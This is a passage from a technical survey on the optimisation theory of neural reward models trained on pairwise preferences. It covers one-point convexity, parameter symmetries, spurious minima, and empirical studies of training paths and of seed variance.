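or about 2 × 10⁻⁶ with the same constants. The factors of d come from bounding a matrix by its largest entry. If a norm bound of 1 on the reward's Hessian and on its rate of change replaced the entry-by-entry bounds, the limit would rise to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. That is over a thousand times the published limit, but it still describes a tiny neighbourhood.

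The condition is also not necessary for learning. In the two-parameter simulation, θ⋆ has length 1.49, so B must be at least that. If all six pairs of trajectories are equally common, the published condition requires B to be below about 2 × 10⁻⁵. But comparisons of (1, 0) with (0, 0) determine θ₁ + θ₁³, which increases with θ₁ and therefore determines θ₁. Comparisons of (0, 1) with (0, 0) determine θ₂ in the same way. The solution is therefore unique, and the estimate converges even though the smallest allowed B is more than 70,000 times the published limit.

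Both theorems concern the exact minimiser of the loss within the ball, but the Hessian bound also helps somewhat in finding it. With unlimited data and the illustrative constants, the loss is strongly convex within about 4 × 10⁻⁶ of θ⋆, so gradient descent with small enough steps would converge if it started that close. The bound gives no reason to expect descent to get that close from a random start.

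### Choosing comparisons by their gradients

The eigenvalue α can also guide the choice of comparisons to collect. Chen and colleagues' online algorithm computes the gradients of the score gaps at the current parameters, then searches for the new pairs that most increase the smallest eigenvalue of the data covariance. Trying every set of pairs would take too long, so they suggest a greedy search that adds one pair at a time. The algorithm then retrains the reward model under a constraint that keeps α above a target, which they set at half of α's current value.

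They tested it on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that learns to run. The reward model had 84 parameters and scored each transition using the current state, the action and the next state. That parameter count would match a network with just two hidden units. The researchers generated 10,000 preferences from the simulator's own reward and trained the first model on 100 of them. They then added 50 more samples, chosen either at random or by their algorithm.

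| Reward model | Accuracy | Pearson correlation with true reward | Spearman correlation with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 samples | 73.39% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Plus 50 random samples | 77.43% | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Plus 50 samples from the algorithm | 96.43% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A policy trained on the last model also performed more like one trained on the true reward than a policy trained on the random-sample model did.

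This is a large gain from 50 samples, and it suggests that gradient coverage is a useful guide for collecting data, at least in a very small model. The experiment doesn't test the error bounds, because Chen and colleagues don't report the distance from θ⋆, how the error falls as n grows, or whether B met the condition. The theorems also require that the network can represent the true reward exactly, which an 84-parameter network probably can't do here because the simulator's reward includes a quadratic penalty on control effort. The algorithm both selects the data and constrains the retraining, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. No people provided labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well the selection works when annotators are inconsistent or don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

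### How the constants grow in a network

Neither paper calculates the derivative bounds for a neural network, but for a small one this takes only a few lines. Let

r = vᵀtanh(Wx),

where x is a vector of inputs, W holds the weights of the hidden layer and v those of the output layer. Call the length of the longest input X. The derivative with respect to v is tanh(Wx), which is no longer than ‖W‖X because |tanh z| ≤ |z|. The derivative with respect to W is no larger than ‖v‖X because the slope of tanh is at most 1. Each layer's Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the size of the other layer, and together they give

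‖∇r‖ ≤ X√(‖v‖² + ‖W‖²) ≤ BX.

The second derivatives satisfy

‖∇²r‖ ≤ X + 0.77X² · maxᵢ|vᵢ|.

The term X comes from multiplying one layer's weights by the other's, as in the two-weight model. The other term comes from the curvature of tanh, whose second derivative never exceeds 0.77. Shrinking the ball reduces the gradient bound but can't bring b₂ below X, because the Hessian's norm equals X for the longest input even when all the weights are zero. So for this network, b₂ is at least b₁/B. If b₁ = B = 1, b₂ is at least 1, which is a hundred times its value in the worked example for Theorem A.2.

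With the constants from its published proof, Theorem A.2 gives no information about this network for any B or X. The estimate is at most 2B from θ⋆, and the gradient of any score gap has length at most 2b₁, so the error in the norm weighted by Σ_D is already at most 4b₁B. As n grows, the quantity under the square root in the theorem's bound stays at least 16b₁b₂B³, which is at least (4b₁B)² because b₂B ≥ b₁.

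Theorem 1 can't apply to this network either, at least with a ball centred at zero. Any such ball that contains θ⋆ also contains −θ⋆, which fits the data equally well because reversing the sign of every weight leaves the reward unchanged. If the theorem applied, the estimate would have to converge to both, so the theorem's conditions must fail for this network at every B. A ball centred close to θ⋆ could exclude −θ⋆, but choosing that centre would require information beyond the comparisons.

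Depth makes the bounds grow much faster. Suppose a tanh network has k layers of weights, including the output layer, each with spectral norm s, and inputs no longer than 1. The gradient with respect to one layer can be as large as the product of the other layers' norms, s^(k−1). For the curvature, consider the last hidden layer. A change in the weights can reach it multiplied by s^(k−2), the bend in tanh squares this factor, and the output layer multiplies the result by s. This contributes up to 0.77s^(2k−3), or nearly the square of the gradient bound. For s = 2 the bounds are:

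| Layers of weights | Gradient for one layer | Curvature from the last tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 25 |
| 8 | 128 | 6,300 |
| 16 | 33,000 | 410 million |

When the norms are 1, neither bound grows exponentially, although the full Hessian still combines contributions from every pair of layers. Norms below 1 make both bounds shrink with depth. But small gradients also make α small, because α can't exceed 4b₁²/d, and the limit on B depends on α^(3/2).

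These are upper bounds, and the true derivatives may be far smaller. A tanh unit with a large input has a slope near zero, so the layers can't all amplify a change at once. But a proof needs bounds that hold throughout the ball, and products of layer norms are the easiest to establish. Networks with ReLU units don't satisfy the assumptions even formally, because their gradients jump wherever a unit switches on or off, and the Hessian doesn't exist there.

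The number of parameters alone can make Theorem 1's condition impossible to meet in practice. For a reward model with a billion trainable parameters, γ = 0.1, and all derivative bounds equal to 1, α is at most 4 × 10⁻⁹, even if the comparisons cover every direction equally. The ball's radius would then have to be below about 2 × 10⁻²⁴.

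## Why neural reward models violate one-point convexity

A typical neural reward model would not be one-point convex even if better proofs enlarged the parameter balls in these theorems. Strong one-point convexity allows only one minimiser in the region where it holds, but a neural network can usually produce the same reward from many different weight settings. These settings often form a continuous surface, so other minimisers lie arbitrarily close to any choice of θ⋆.

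### One pair and two weights

The two-weight reward model, r(x) = abx, is simple enough to check by hand. With a feature difference of 1 and a true score gap of 1, the gradient of the expected loss is

∇f(a, b) = (σ(ab) − 0.731) · (b, a),

which is zero everywhere on the curve ab = 1, whose two branches pass through (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

Take θ⋆ = (1, 1). The gradient is zero at (2, 0.5), which is on the curve and 1.12 away from θ⋆. The strong one-point inequality would therefore require 0 ≥ 1.25μ, which no positive μ satisfies. The inequality also fails in any smaller region around θ⋆, because every neighbourhood of θ⋆ contains other points on the curve. The approximate version doesn't give a useful guarantee either. The curve reaches the edge of any ball around θ⋆, so the best bound the contraction proof can give on the final distance from θ⋆ is 1.4 times the ball's radius, which is weaker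 than knowing that the parameters are in the ball.

Away from the curve, a descent step can increase the distance from θ⋆. At (3, 0.4), the score gap is 1.2, which is slightly too large, and the gradient is about (0.015, 0.112). The displacement from (1, 1) is (2, −0.6), so the inner product is 0.030 − 0.067 = −0.037. Descent reduces the gap mainly by lowering b, because the product ab is more sensitive to b when a is large. With small steps, descent ends near (2.99, 0.33). This point is farther from (1, 1) than the starting point, but it gives every response the correct score. Small steps leave a² − b² almost unchanged, so the starting point determines which solution descent reaches.

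The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition still holds near the curve. The loss as a function of the gap has a second derivative of at least 0.105 for gaps between 0.5 and 2, so half its squared slope is at least 0.105 times the excess loss. The squared gradient norm with respect to (a, b) is a² + b² times that squared slope. Since a² + b² ≥ 2ab ≥ 1, the condition holds with μ = 0.105 wherever 0.5 ≤ ab ≤ 2, a region that contains both branches.

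Descent in this region reduces the excess loss by a constant factor per step if the steps are small enough. The curvature across the curve is 0.39 at (1, 1) but about 20 at (10, 0.1), so a step size that works near the balanced solution may overshoot near the unbalanced one.

The condition fails at the origin, which is a saddle point that descent leaves slowly. From (0.001, 0.001), with a step size of 0.1, descent takes about 280 steps to reach (0.5, 0.5). Descent without noise converges to the saddle if it starts with b = −a.

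### Copies of every solution

Larger networks also have many equivalent solutions. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the reward unchanged. Reordering a layer of 4,096 different units therefore gives more than 10¹³⁰⁰⁰ equivalent copies of every minimiser.

These copies are separate points, so one-point convexity could still hold near one of them, but only in a limited region. Let p and q be the vectors of all incoming and outgoing weights of two units in θ⋆. At the midpoint between θ⋆ and the copy that swaps these units, both units have weights (p + q)/2. Because they are identical there, the loss has the same gradient with respect to each, but the displacement from θ⋆ is (q − p)/2 for one and (p − q)/2 for the other. Their contributions to the inner product therefore cancel for any data, and the strong one-point inequality fails.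 The midpoint is at distance ‖p − q‖/√2 from θ⋆, so if the two most similar units differ by 0.1, the condition can hold only in a ball around θ⋆ of radius less than 0.071. The identity matrix in Li and Yuan's network rules out such swaps.

A ReLU unit's weights can also vary continuously without changing the network's output. Because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for every c > 0, dividing the unit's outgoing weights by c cancels the effect of multiplying its incoming weights by c. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) removes this redundancy, which ordinary training keeps, by describing each unit with a direction of length 1 and a single number for its size.

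Attention layers, which move information between the words of a text, have a larger family of equivalent solutions. Each attention head applies a value matrix V and later an output matrix O, and only the product OV affects the result. Replacing V with AV and O with OA⁻¹ therefore leaves the reward unchanged for any invertible matrix A. If V has 128 rows, A has 16,384 entries that can vary continuously. In a model with 32 layers and 8 value matrices per layer, this alone would create about 4.2 million flat directions. The query and key matrices, which determine how much attention each word gets, allow similar changes, though fewer choices of A work for these matrices if the model rotates queries and keys to encode word positions.

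Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, removes some of these families. Adding 0.005(a² + b²) to the loss in the two-weight example leaves only two minimisers, at about (0.97, 0.97) and (−0.97, −0.97). The curvature along the formerly flat direction is just 0.02, and the fitted score gap drops from 1 to 0.95. Other continuous families remain, because a ReLU unit can be split into two parallel units, with its incoming and outgoing weights scaled by √t in one and √(1 − t) in the other, without changing the reward or the penalty. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, similarly observe that merging units that point the same way leaves the objective unchanged in their convex version of the penalised problem.

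### Flat directions that more data cannot remove

A continuous symmetry forces α, the smallest eigenvalue of the data covariance, to be zero. Suppose the parameters can move along a smooth path θ(t) that starts at θ⋆ with velocity v ≠ 0, and the reward of every response stays the same. No score gap changes along the path, so differentiating at t = 0 gives ⟨∇η, v⟩ = 0 for every possible pair. Therefore

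vᵀΣ_D v = average of ⟨∇η, v⟩² = 0.

This argument holds for any number of comparisons, however they were chosen. In the two-weight example at (1, 1), v is (1, −1) and the eigenvalues of Σ_D are 2 and 0. Chen and colleagues' theorem for nonlinear rewards requires α > 0, so it can't apply to a reward model with ReLU layers or standard attention unless something else fixes the redundant weights.

α is also zero when there are more parameters than comparisons. Each comparison adds one outer product to Σ_D, so with n comparisons and d parameters, at least d − n eigenvalues are zero. More can be zero when the comparisons come from splitting rankings into pairs. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, but every gap is a difference of two of the nine scores, so the gradients of the gaps span at most eight directions.

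Suppose people label each of the n pairs several times, and the model matches every observed win rate. If the gradients of the n score gaps are linearly independent, the implicit function theorem gives a surface of dimension d − n through the solution along which no gap changes. The loss is constant on this surface, so the strong one-point inequality fails. With only one label per pair, no minimiser has linearly independent gradients, because the loss gradient could vanish there only if every residual were zero, which would require infinite score gaps. Collecting more comparisons can remove flat directions caused by a shortage of data, but not those caused by a symmetry, and a model with billions of parameters would need billions of comparisons.

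The symmetry argument need not apply to tanh networks, because tanh(cz) is not a multiple of tanh(z). With enough varied comparisons, α is positive for a network with one hidden layer and no bias terms, provided that every unit has non-zero incoming and outgoing weights and no two units have the same incoming weights up to sign. The proof extends the inputs to complex numbers along a typical line through zero. Each unit's contribution then becomes infinite at certain points, and the unit whose input changes fastest along the line has the points closest to zero. No other unit can cancel its contribution there, so a flat direction can't change that unit's weights. Repeating the argument for the remaining units rules out flat directions.

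In such a network, swapping units or flipping the signs of all of a unit's weights still turns any solution into an equivalent one. α may also be tiny. If the incoming weights of two units differ by 0.1 and every input has norm at most 1, some changes to the two units almost cancel each other, so α is below 10⁻⁷. The radius in Chen and colleagues' theorem includes the factor α^(3/2), which is then below about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

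### What an extra unit does

Flat directions can break one-point convexity even without rescaling. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape of Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) studies a student network that sums the outputs of n ReLU units, with all outgoing weights equal to 1. The inputs are standard Gaussian, and the correct outputs come from a teacher network of the same form with k units, whose weight vectors are orthogonal unit vectors. Training minimises the expected squared error.

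If n = k, the global minima are the k! orderings of the teacher's units. Safran and colleagues prove that every eigenvalue of the Hessian at these minima is at least 1/4 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.09. The loss is therefore strongly convex near each minimum, though the theorem doesn't bound the size of these neighborhoods.

If the student has more units than the teacher (n > k), at least two student units must share a teacher unit at any global minimum without zero units. Each has a fraction of the teacher unit's weight vector, and the fractions can be any positive numbers that add up to 1. The loss has negative curvature at points arbitrarily close to every such minimum. Even near the minimum, the loss is not strongly one-point convex towards it and doesn't satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Safran and colleagues prove that these two conditions fail even if each unit can move only at right angles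 to its own weight vector, which rules out merely shifting weight between units.

The smallest case shows why. Suppose the teacher's only unit has weights (1, 0), and two student units each have weights (0.5, 0). Now change the student's weights to (0.5, ε) and (0.5, −ε). The sum of the weight vectors is still (1, 0), so the student makes no error when both units are active or both are inactive. It errs only on a thin wedge of inputs that activate just one of them. The probability of the wedge and the errors inside it are both of order ε, so the average squared error is of order ε³. With the loss defined as half the average squared error, small ε gives

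- loss ≈ 0.42ε³,
- gradient norm ≈ 0.90ε²,
- inner product of the gradient with the displacement ≈ 1.27ε³.

The squared distance from the minimum is 2ε², so the one-point convexity constant is at most 0.64ε. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz constant is at most 0.95ε. Both bounds go to zero as ε does, so neither condition holds with a fixed positive constant. Gradient domination still holds at these points because the gradient norm is much larger than the loss. Descent from these points still converges to a global minimum, but the loss after t steps falls like 1/t³ instead of shrinking by a constant factor at each step.

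If the student is a reward model trained on comparisons of Gaussian inputs, the powers of ε stay the same and only the constants change. This is because the comparison loss behaves like a weighted squared error in the score gaps near a solution.

Safran and colleagues also show that the directions that violate one-point convexity are unusual. The condition holds unless the displacements of student units that share a teacher unit nearly cancel, as ε and −ε do. For random displacements at right angles to the units, the main term of their lower bound averages about 0.34. They prove that gradient descent with random perturbations gets close to the minimum if a leftover term in the bound does no harm, an assumption they checked only numerically. However, random directions may be too favourable a test. The loss is steep along displacements that don't cancel, so descent removes them quickly, and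 most of the displacement left late in training probably does cancel.

### Minima with the wrong reward

Some failures occur far from any solution. Suppose the reward is a · ReLU(bx) and the two responses have features x = 2 and x = 1. For b > 0, the reward is abx. For b < 0, both rewards are zero, so the loss is 0.69 throughout that half of the parameter plane, above its minimum of 0.58. Every point there is a local minimum, and gradient descent that starts there never moves.

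A larger network may escape through its other units, but even networks with every unit active can have spurious (non-global) local minima. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, prove this in the same teacher–student setting for every n = k from 6 to 20, and for some cases with n = k + 1. They first ran gradient descent until it nearly stopped at a point with a clearly positive loss. They then used exact computer arithmetic to bound the gradient, the Hessian and the third derivatives, and these bounds guarantee a local minimum very close by, with a loss too high to be global. The result extends to higher input dimensions and, with high probability, to random teachers in high dimensions.

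The minima are also easy to hit. For each network size, Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points:

| Teacher units k | Runs ending at a spurious minimum, n = k | Same, n = k + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | None found |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

They found none with two or more extra units, for n up to 20.

Locally, these points look like good solutions. The Hessian is positive definite there, so the loss is strongly convex around them, and gradient descent started nearby converges at a geometric rate to the wrong network. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition fails in any region that contains one of these points. They still fit much better than a constant prediction. For k = 6, the loss at the spurious minimum is about 0.025, compared with 1.02 for always predicting the average output.

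Extra units can turn spurious minima into saddles. Splitting one unit into two parallel ones leaves the network's output unchanged and the gradient at zero, but gives the parameters new directions to move in. Safran and colleagues prove that, for n ≤ k, splitting a suitable unit turns a spurious minimum into a saddle if the lengths of the student's weight vectors add up to at most k. All the minima they found in experiments with k from 6 to 100 met this condition, and splitting any unit produced a saddle. This may explain why extra units help in practice even though they make the loss less convex near its global minima.

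How much extra student units help depends on the teacher. Zimmermann and colleagues construct a teacher with three units in two dimensions, at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°, for which a spurious minimum exists at every student width of three or more. They also prove that a skip connection, which adds a trainable linear function of the input to the output, can remove the problem. If the teacher's weight vectors lie in a plane, its outgoing weights are positive, and the student is at least as wide as the teacher, then with the skip connection every local minimum with non-negative outgoing weights fits the teacher exactly. The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent reaches one of these minima. Language models generated the proofs, and the researchers provide versions that the proof checker Lean can verify.

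These results are for networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared error on Gaussian inputs. They rule out any general theorem that extra width removes spurious minima, but they don't show how often training a large reward model ends at a spurious minimum.

### Distance to the nearest solution

Many of the violations concern the parameters and not the reward. The point (2, 0.5) is a problem only because the proof insists on reaching (1, 1), and both give the same scores. A natural repair is to compare each θ with the minimiser nearest to it, θ̄, and to require

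⟨∇f(θ), θ − θ̄⟩ ≥ μ‖θ − θ̄‖².

Karimi and colleagues use this version of the condition. The contraction proof needs only one more step. Expanding the square bounds the distance from the next point to θ̄, and the next point's nearest minimiser is no farther away than θ̄, so the distance to the set of minimisers shrinks by the same factor as before.

At (3, 0.4), the nearest minimiser is about (2.993, 0.334). Using this minimiser changes the inner product from −0.037 to 0.0075, which is 1.7 times the squared distance. The copies produced by reordering units, rescaling layers or transforming attention matrices no longer break the proof by themselves, since it doesn't matter which copy descent approaches. If the reward is Lipschitz in its parameters, the scores converge too.

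The repair doesn't work for the extra ReLU unit. The minimiser nearest to (0.5, ε) and (0.5, −ε) is the one with two equal halves, so the one-point constant is still at most 0.64ε. Although this direction leads away from the set of minimisers, the loss rises too slowly along it for any quadratic lower bound to hold.

Zhan and colleagues avoid this difficulty by measuring error in the reward function rather than in its parameters, so how the parameters produce the score gaps does not matter. But the optimiser still has to make the excess loss small.

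Saddles and spurious minima can prevent that, whichever distance the proof uses. Noise usually pushes descent off a saddle like the one at (0, 0), because the loss falls on two sides. At a strict spurious minimum, the loss rises in every direction, so small perturbations don't help descent escape.

Even a perfect optimiser can't choose correctly between rewards that agree on the training comparisons and differ elsewhere. Add a hidden unit to the two-weight example,

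r(x) = abx + c · ReLU(x − 5),

and suppose every response in the training data has a feature below 5. The new unit is never active on the data, so the loss is lowest whenever ab = 1, for any value of c. A response with x = 10 scores 25 if c = 3 and −5 if c = −3. Both models are at zero distance from the set of minimisers, and their score gaps match on every training pair.

The gradient with respect to c is always zero, so descent leaves c at its random starting value. Two training runs can therefore reach the same loss but rank x = 10 and x = 4 differently. Weight decay would push c to zero, but that value would come from the penalty, not from people's stated preferences. Determining c requires comparisons that include responses with x above 5, and a policy trained on the model with c = 3 would produce such responses.

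## What measurements of trained networks show

Gradient descent visits only a tiny part of a network's parameter space, so one-point convexity could fail globally and still hold along the training path. Researchers have tested this on image classifiers and a small language model by checking whether the gradients point away from the final weights. For reward models, the evidence is less direct and comes mostly from retraining them and comparing their scores.

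### Angles along the training path

Guille-Escuret, Naganuma and colleagues (2023), in *No Wrong Turns*, trained each network twice with the same starting weights and data order. The first run supplied the final weights θ_T. During the second, they recorded the cosine of the angle between each batch's gradient and θ_t − θ_T, the displacement from the final weights. When the cosine is positive, a small enough gradient descent step reduces the distance to θ_T. The cosine is also the ratio μ/L from the contraction proof, measured at a single point.

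The cosine was almost always positive. ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, had no negative values at any step of its training run on CIFAR-10 images, and most values lay between 0.0075 and 0.02. A larger classifier trained on ImageNet had a few negative values, in the first epoch (one pass through the data) and near the end. A transformer trained to predict words in WikiText-2 had none.

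A cosine of 0.01 corresponds to an angle of 89.4 degrees, so even a step of the best size shrinks the distance to θ_T by only 0.005%. Halving the distance would take about 14,000 such steps, or 71 epochs on CIFAR-10. Still, 0.01 looks like a clear signal, because two unrelated directions in 11 million dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.0003.

That comparison is too generous, though, because every gradient helps to determine where training ends. For plain gradient descent with step size s, the displacement is s times the sum of all remaining gradients, so

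⟨g_t, θ_t − θ_T⟩ = s(‖g_t‖² + Σ_{j>t} ⟨g_t, g_j⟩).

The first term is positive whatever the loss looks like. In a random walk in many dimensions the second term is negligible, and the cosine is about one over the square root of the number of remaining steps. Guille-Escuret and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They answer that a random walk's cosine rises towards the end, while the networks' stays roughly constant for most of training. But over the first half of a run, a random walk's cosine rises only by a factor of 1.4. Its size is also close to what they measured for the two image classifiers:

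| Network and data | Steps | Measured cosine | Random walk, at the start | Random walk, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 37,000 | Mostly 0.0075–0.02 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 900,000 | Above 0.0018 for most of training | 0.0017 | 0.003 |
| Transformer, WikiText-2 | 37,000 | Above 0.05 after the second epoch | 0.005 | 0.007 |

(The ImageNet row lets the random walk's steps shrink on the same schedule as the network's. The WikiText-2 row assumes sequences of 35 words, the default in the code that the experiment adapted.)

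The effect of batch size also fits a random walk. The measured cosine seems to grow with the square root of the batch size, as it would in a random walk, because larger batches mean fewer steps per epoch.

Other results do not fit a random walk. On CIFAR-10, the cosines for budgets of 100 to 280 epochs were similar until near the end of training, whereas a random walk's initial cosine would be 1.7 times as large for the shortest budget as for the longest. The transformer gives the strongest evidence of real geometric regularity, since a random walk's cosine would reach 0.05 only in its last 400 steps. Positive cosines aren't guaranteed, though. Guille-Escuret and colleagues built two test functions, one convex but noisy and the other smooth but rippled, and descent produced negative cosines on both.

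### Star-convex paths

An earlier study looked for a related property. A loss f is star-convex about θ⋆ if, for every θ,

⟨∇f(θ), θ − θ⋆⟩ ≥ f(θ) − f⋆.

Star-convexity is the convexity inequality with one of its two points fixed at the minimiser. In *SGD Converges to Global Minimum in Deep Learning via Star-convex Path*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2019) required only that the inequality hold along the training path when summed over each epoch. They trained three image classifiers (a multi-layer perceptron, a variant of AlexNet and a variant of Inception) to nearly zero loss without momentum, weight decay or dropout, and used the final weights as the minimiser θ⋆.

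On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, all three paths satisfied the inequality in every epoch. On CIFAR-10, they did so after the first several epochs. For single steps, the inequality usually held until the loss was close to zero.

Zhou and colleagues prove that descent converges to a global minimiser under the stepwise condition, but their experiments do not establish that the theorem's assumptions hold. The theorem requires the inequality to hold for every minimiser of the sampled example's loss, whereas the experiments check only the final weights. It also requires one set of weights to minimise the loss on every example at once. No finite weights do that with cross-entropy, the kind of loss that reward models use, because the loss on an example keeps falling as the model assigns a higher probability to the correct label.

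A reward model would come close to such a shared minimum only by fitting every label, including the 27% that favor the lower-scoring response when the true score gap is 1. Developers normally stop training long before that. When Zhou and colleagues trained perceptrons too small to reach zero loss, far fewer steps satisfied the inequality, so the evidence is weakest in the setting most like reward learning.

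### A regular path to an arbitrary end point

Both studies choose θ⋆ after the run, and training can move steadily toward its stopping point even if the loss has no minimiser. The loss in the citation example, where people made the same choice in all ten comparisons, has no minimiser. If training starts at θ = 0 and stops at 5 or 8, every gradient points directly away from the stopping point and every step satisfies the star-convex inequality.

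Zhou and colleagues found something similar in real networks. When they moved the reference point to the weights after 60, 80, 100 or 120 epochs, the epoch-level inequality still held after an initial phase, which they take as a sign that the result doesn't depend on the choice of reference point. The test therefore can't identify a correct solution, since several pass it.

The measurements are even less informative about the reward on new responses. In the example with the extra unit c · ReLU(x − 5), which the training data never activate, runs that start with c = 3 and c = −3 have identical angles at every step but assign different rewards to a response with x = 10.

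### Retraining with different seeds

If training stayed in one strongly one-point-convex region, runs with different random seeds would converge to the same weights and so to the same reward. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size.

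The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data. At the largest size, accuracy was 71.4% for summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2% for a dialogue assistant, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 percentage points. But equally accurate models can be wrong on different pairs, so two models that are each wrong on 28.6% of pairs could disagree on as many as 57.2% of them.

A more direct test had the reward models pick the best of several outputs from the same policy. The 3-billion-parameter models made the same choice this often:

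| Outputs to choose from | Summaries, different pretraining | Summaries, same pretraining | Dialogue, different pretraining | Dialogue, same pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 86% | 81% | 86% |
| 16 | 40% | 57% | 44% | 55% |
| 32 | 32% | 50% | 35% | 47% |

Among reward models with the same pretraining, agreement on the best of 16 summaries was lower at the largest size (57%) than at the smallest (70%).

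Picking the highest-scoring output also exaggerates its reward. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose from 0.67 for a random summary to 2.88 for the chosen one. Reward models with different pretraining gave the chosen summaries 2.35, so about a quarter of the apparent gain disappeared. As reinforcement learning proceeded, the reward models' rankings of the policy's outputs became less correlated, especially with a weak Kullback–Leibler penalty.

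Reward models trained from different seeds can agree and still be wrong. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained dialogue policies against five reward models with different pretraining, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50% for three of them. It rose just as far for a policy trained on the average of all five, because averaging can't remove an error the models share.

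*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) extends the seed comparison to a newer language model, Gemma-2B-it. It trained ten reward heads on the same data, on top of the frozen model, and scored the preferred responses in four parts of RewardBench, a standard test set. The variance across the ten scores ranged from 3 to 14, with a mean above 4 in every part. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2, and a reward gap of 2 is enough to move a predicted preference from 50% to 88%.

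These variances may overstate the disagreement, because each model can add its own constant to all scores for a prompt, which raises the variance without changing any ranking. Eisenstein and colleagues largely prevented this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair.

Disagreement between training seeds doesn't have to come from non-convexity. If each Gemma head was a single linear layer, its loss was convex, and the ten heads could differ only because the comparisons left the loss nearly flat in some directions or because training stopped early. Seed experiments therefore show that the data and training procedure don't determine the reward, but they can't distinguish flat directions from separate minima.

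Even held-out accuracy is less stable on some tasks than Eisenstein and colleagues found. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports results for language models fine-tuned on standard comprehension tests with five seeds. On one of them, accuracy had a variance of 18.2, which is a standard deviation of more than 4 percentage points.

### Overfitting and growing scores

OpenAI's InstructGPT team noticed that a reward model's test loss can get worse after a single epoch. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) reproduced this in *Iterative Data Smoothing* with reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They replaced the human labels in a dialogue dataset with choices simulated from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, so the labels followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Ordinary training still began to overfit after one or two epochs, so inconsistent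 annotators can't be the only cause.

Growing score gaps would produce this pattern even if the ranking never changed. Suppose a model ranks 70% of test pairs correctly and gives every pair a gap of the same size. The test loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the gap is 0.85. If the gap grows to 3, accuracy is still 70%, but the loss rises to 0.95, which is worse than the 0.69 from giving each answer a 50% probability. The curvature that the proofs rely on also falls as the gap grows.

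Zhu and colleagues explain the growth with a smaller version of their four-action problem. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the data compare the first two a thousand times but the first and third only once. This version has no parameter bound, so the single comparison makes the estimated gap infinite. Their network experiments track the loss, so they don't show how fast real score gaps grow. Zhou and colleagues measured the length of the weight vector in image classifiers and found that it kept growing logarithmically after the loss was nearly zero. Growth in the one-feature citation example is also logarithmic, at about 0.7 each time the number of steps doubles. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that low reward variance slows policy training, so small scores aren't automatically better.

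Stopping early helps because it limits how much a rare comparison can change the scores. After one gradient step from equal scores, each response's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the three-response example, these differences are about 462, −462 and either 1 or −1, so the first response scores highest whichever way the single comparison went.

Iterative data smoothing is meant to keep this advantage during longer training. After each epoch, it moves every label part of the way towards the model's prediction. For pairs that appear often in the data, the scores reach the observed win rate before the labels have moved much, while for rare pairs the labels drift towards 50% before the scores have moved. In the network experiments, the test loss fell until it levelled off. A policy trained on the resulting reward kept improving when scored by the 6-billion-parameter model,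 while one trained on the ordinary reward began to get worse within a few thousand steps.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the method's idealised dynamics have only one stationary point, where every reward gap is zero and every label is 50%. The theory therefore doesn't describe convergence to a correct reward. The useful reward occurs partway through training, which has to stop before the model loses all information about the preferences.

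### Curvature and connectivity

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no Hessian spectrum or loss-landscape map of a complete neural reward model. The closest is *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), which estimates the uncertainty of the scores by computing the Hessian of a head with about 512 parameters on a frozen language model. This Hessian excludes all the layers that could make the loss non-convex.

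*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports strong positive and negative curvature in policies trained on preferences. In the output layer of a model trained with DPO, the largest Hessian eigenvalue averaged 149.6 and the smallest −143.1. Two other methods gave smallest eigenvalues of −106.9 and −81.4. These figures don't apply to reward models, because a linear reward head can't produce negative curvature, whereas DPO's score is a log-probability, which is nonlinear in the output layer's weights. Averaging the extreme eigenvalues of separate batches also exaggerates both extremes, because the batch losses curve in different directions and their curvatures partly cancel in the full loss.

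*A Geometric Perspective on Stabilizing Value Conflict Resolution* (2026) maps the loss around language models' weights along the two directions of greatest curvature. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with human feedback, the map shows a slope instead of a valley, so the final weights were not at a minimum of the mapped loss. Other models in the study were in round valleys, but their loss could still be flat or descend in directions that a two-dimensional map doesn't show.

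Weight averaging provides some indirect evidence about how separately trained reward models are connected. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), averaging the weights of reward models trained under different conditions makes them more reliable on unfamiliar data. Averaging mirror-image solutions such as (1, 1) and (−1, −1) would produce a model that scores everything zero, so if averaging works, the models probably lie in the same low-loss region. *Rewarded soups* (2023) adopts a similar working hypothesis for policies and ties it to starting from the same pretrained weights.

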